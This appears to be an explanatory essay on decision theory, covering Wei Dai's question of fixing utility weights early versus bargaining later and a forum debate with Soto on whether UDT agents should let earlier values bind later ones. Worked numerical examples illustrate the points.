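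Suppose the AI will control 1 unit of resources, which will produce 10 units of utility if spent on one person's goal and 1 if spent on the other's. Each person is equally likely to have the easier goal. If the AI gives both people's utilities equal weight, it will spend everything on the easier goal. If it uses Nash's bargaining rule, with a value of 0 for both people if they fail to agree, it will divide the resources equally.

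| Agreement | Person with the easier goal | Person with the harder goal | What each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Bargaining later | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Before the facts are known, both people prefer to fix the weights, but afterwards one of them has nothing and would like to renegotiate. Even if the two goals turn out to be equally easy, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give everything to the person with the larger weight. Dai expected that weights chosen early would usually look wrong once the facts were known.

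Dai also asked whether the two should bargain as if they knew less than they do. If they already know whose goal is easier, pretending not to know would restore the deal worth 5 to each on average, but the person with the harder goal would be agreeing to get nothing.

A commenter applied Dai's problem to a single person with conflicting values. The problem suggests keeping the conflicting "selves" separate until more of the relevant mathematics is known, rather than merging them into one agent with a weighted average of their utility functions. Another participant considered this the safe default, because keeping information does little harm when nobody understands well enough which parts are irrelevant. The ticket buyer might follow this advice by waiting to decide how to weigh enjoyment against sobriety until it knows how much of each it can have. But it would give up the benefits of an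 early deal and would still need a way to compare units.

### Whether earlier values should bind

Under UDT, an agent chooses a policy using its earlier beliefs. In some versions, it still uses its present utility function. A participant in a forum discussion with Soto found this suspicious. If the beliefs are so early that the agent doesn't know who or where it is, it is unclear how it could know what it cares about.

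The participant proposed that the earlier agent choose both a policy and a method for learning values from experience. It would judge the pair by its preferences at the time, including preferences about how its values should develop. The earlier agent could then tell the later one to change its utility function. The participant thought this was no odder than telling the later agent to change its policy, since the agent's present values also came from some earlier process.

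Soto replied that UDT doesn't need to change. The agent can maximize an unknown quantity U and treat whatever it learns about its values as observations. It might learn, for example, that dogs provide a lot of U. But Soto thought that such an agent would be too easily swayed by the possibility that it cares about something easy to produce. Suppose it must act while 80 percent confident that it values paperclips and 20 percent confident that it values lollipops, and it can make either one paperclip or ten lollipops. If each item is worth 1 unit of U when the agent values it, the agent makes lollipops, because 0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1.

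The other participant answered that UDT already recommends similar trades, such as giving up one's resources in a variant of the paperclip and staple problem. But they did not accept every such trade, and thought it would be "nuts" to give everything to an agent that wants to create pain just because pain is easy to create.

The participant also held that an agent never observes utility directly, so it needs a method for inferring values from experience. Soto agreed, but objected that a fixed method chosen at the start suits only agents with rigid values. Real agents build up their values slowly, while their concepts and ways of planning also change.

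Part of the dispute seems to depend on whether the earlier agent was unsure of its values or had mixed values. Suppose it expects to end up valuing only paperclips or only lollipops, with equal probability. One of the two will be easy to make and the other hard, also with equal probability, and it will be able to make ten of the easy thing or one of the hard thing. Its policies compare as follows:

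| Policy | Judged by the values it ends up with | Judged by an equal mix of both values |
|---|---|---|
| Make what it ends up valuing | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Make whatever is easy | 5 | 5 |

If the agent is unsure what it values now and expects to find out, it should use the middle column and let its later values guide it. Using the last column would repeat the mistake of the agent that won't ask about cakes. But if it now cares about both equally and expects to stop caring about one, the last column is correct by its own standards, and it has a reason to bind its later self to making whatever is easy.

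The ticket buyer's past enjoyment of wine could be evidence about what the buyer still values, in which case later evidence can outweigh it. It could instead reflect a value the buyer has since lost, and then the buyer has to decide whether its earlier self's values should still influence what it does now.
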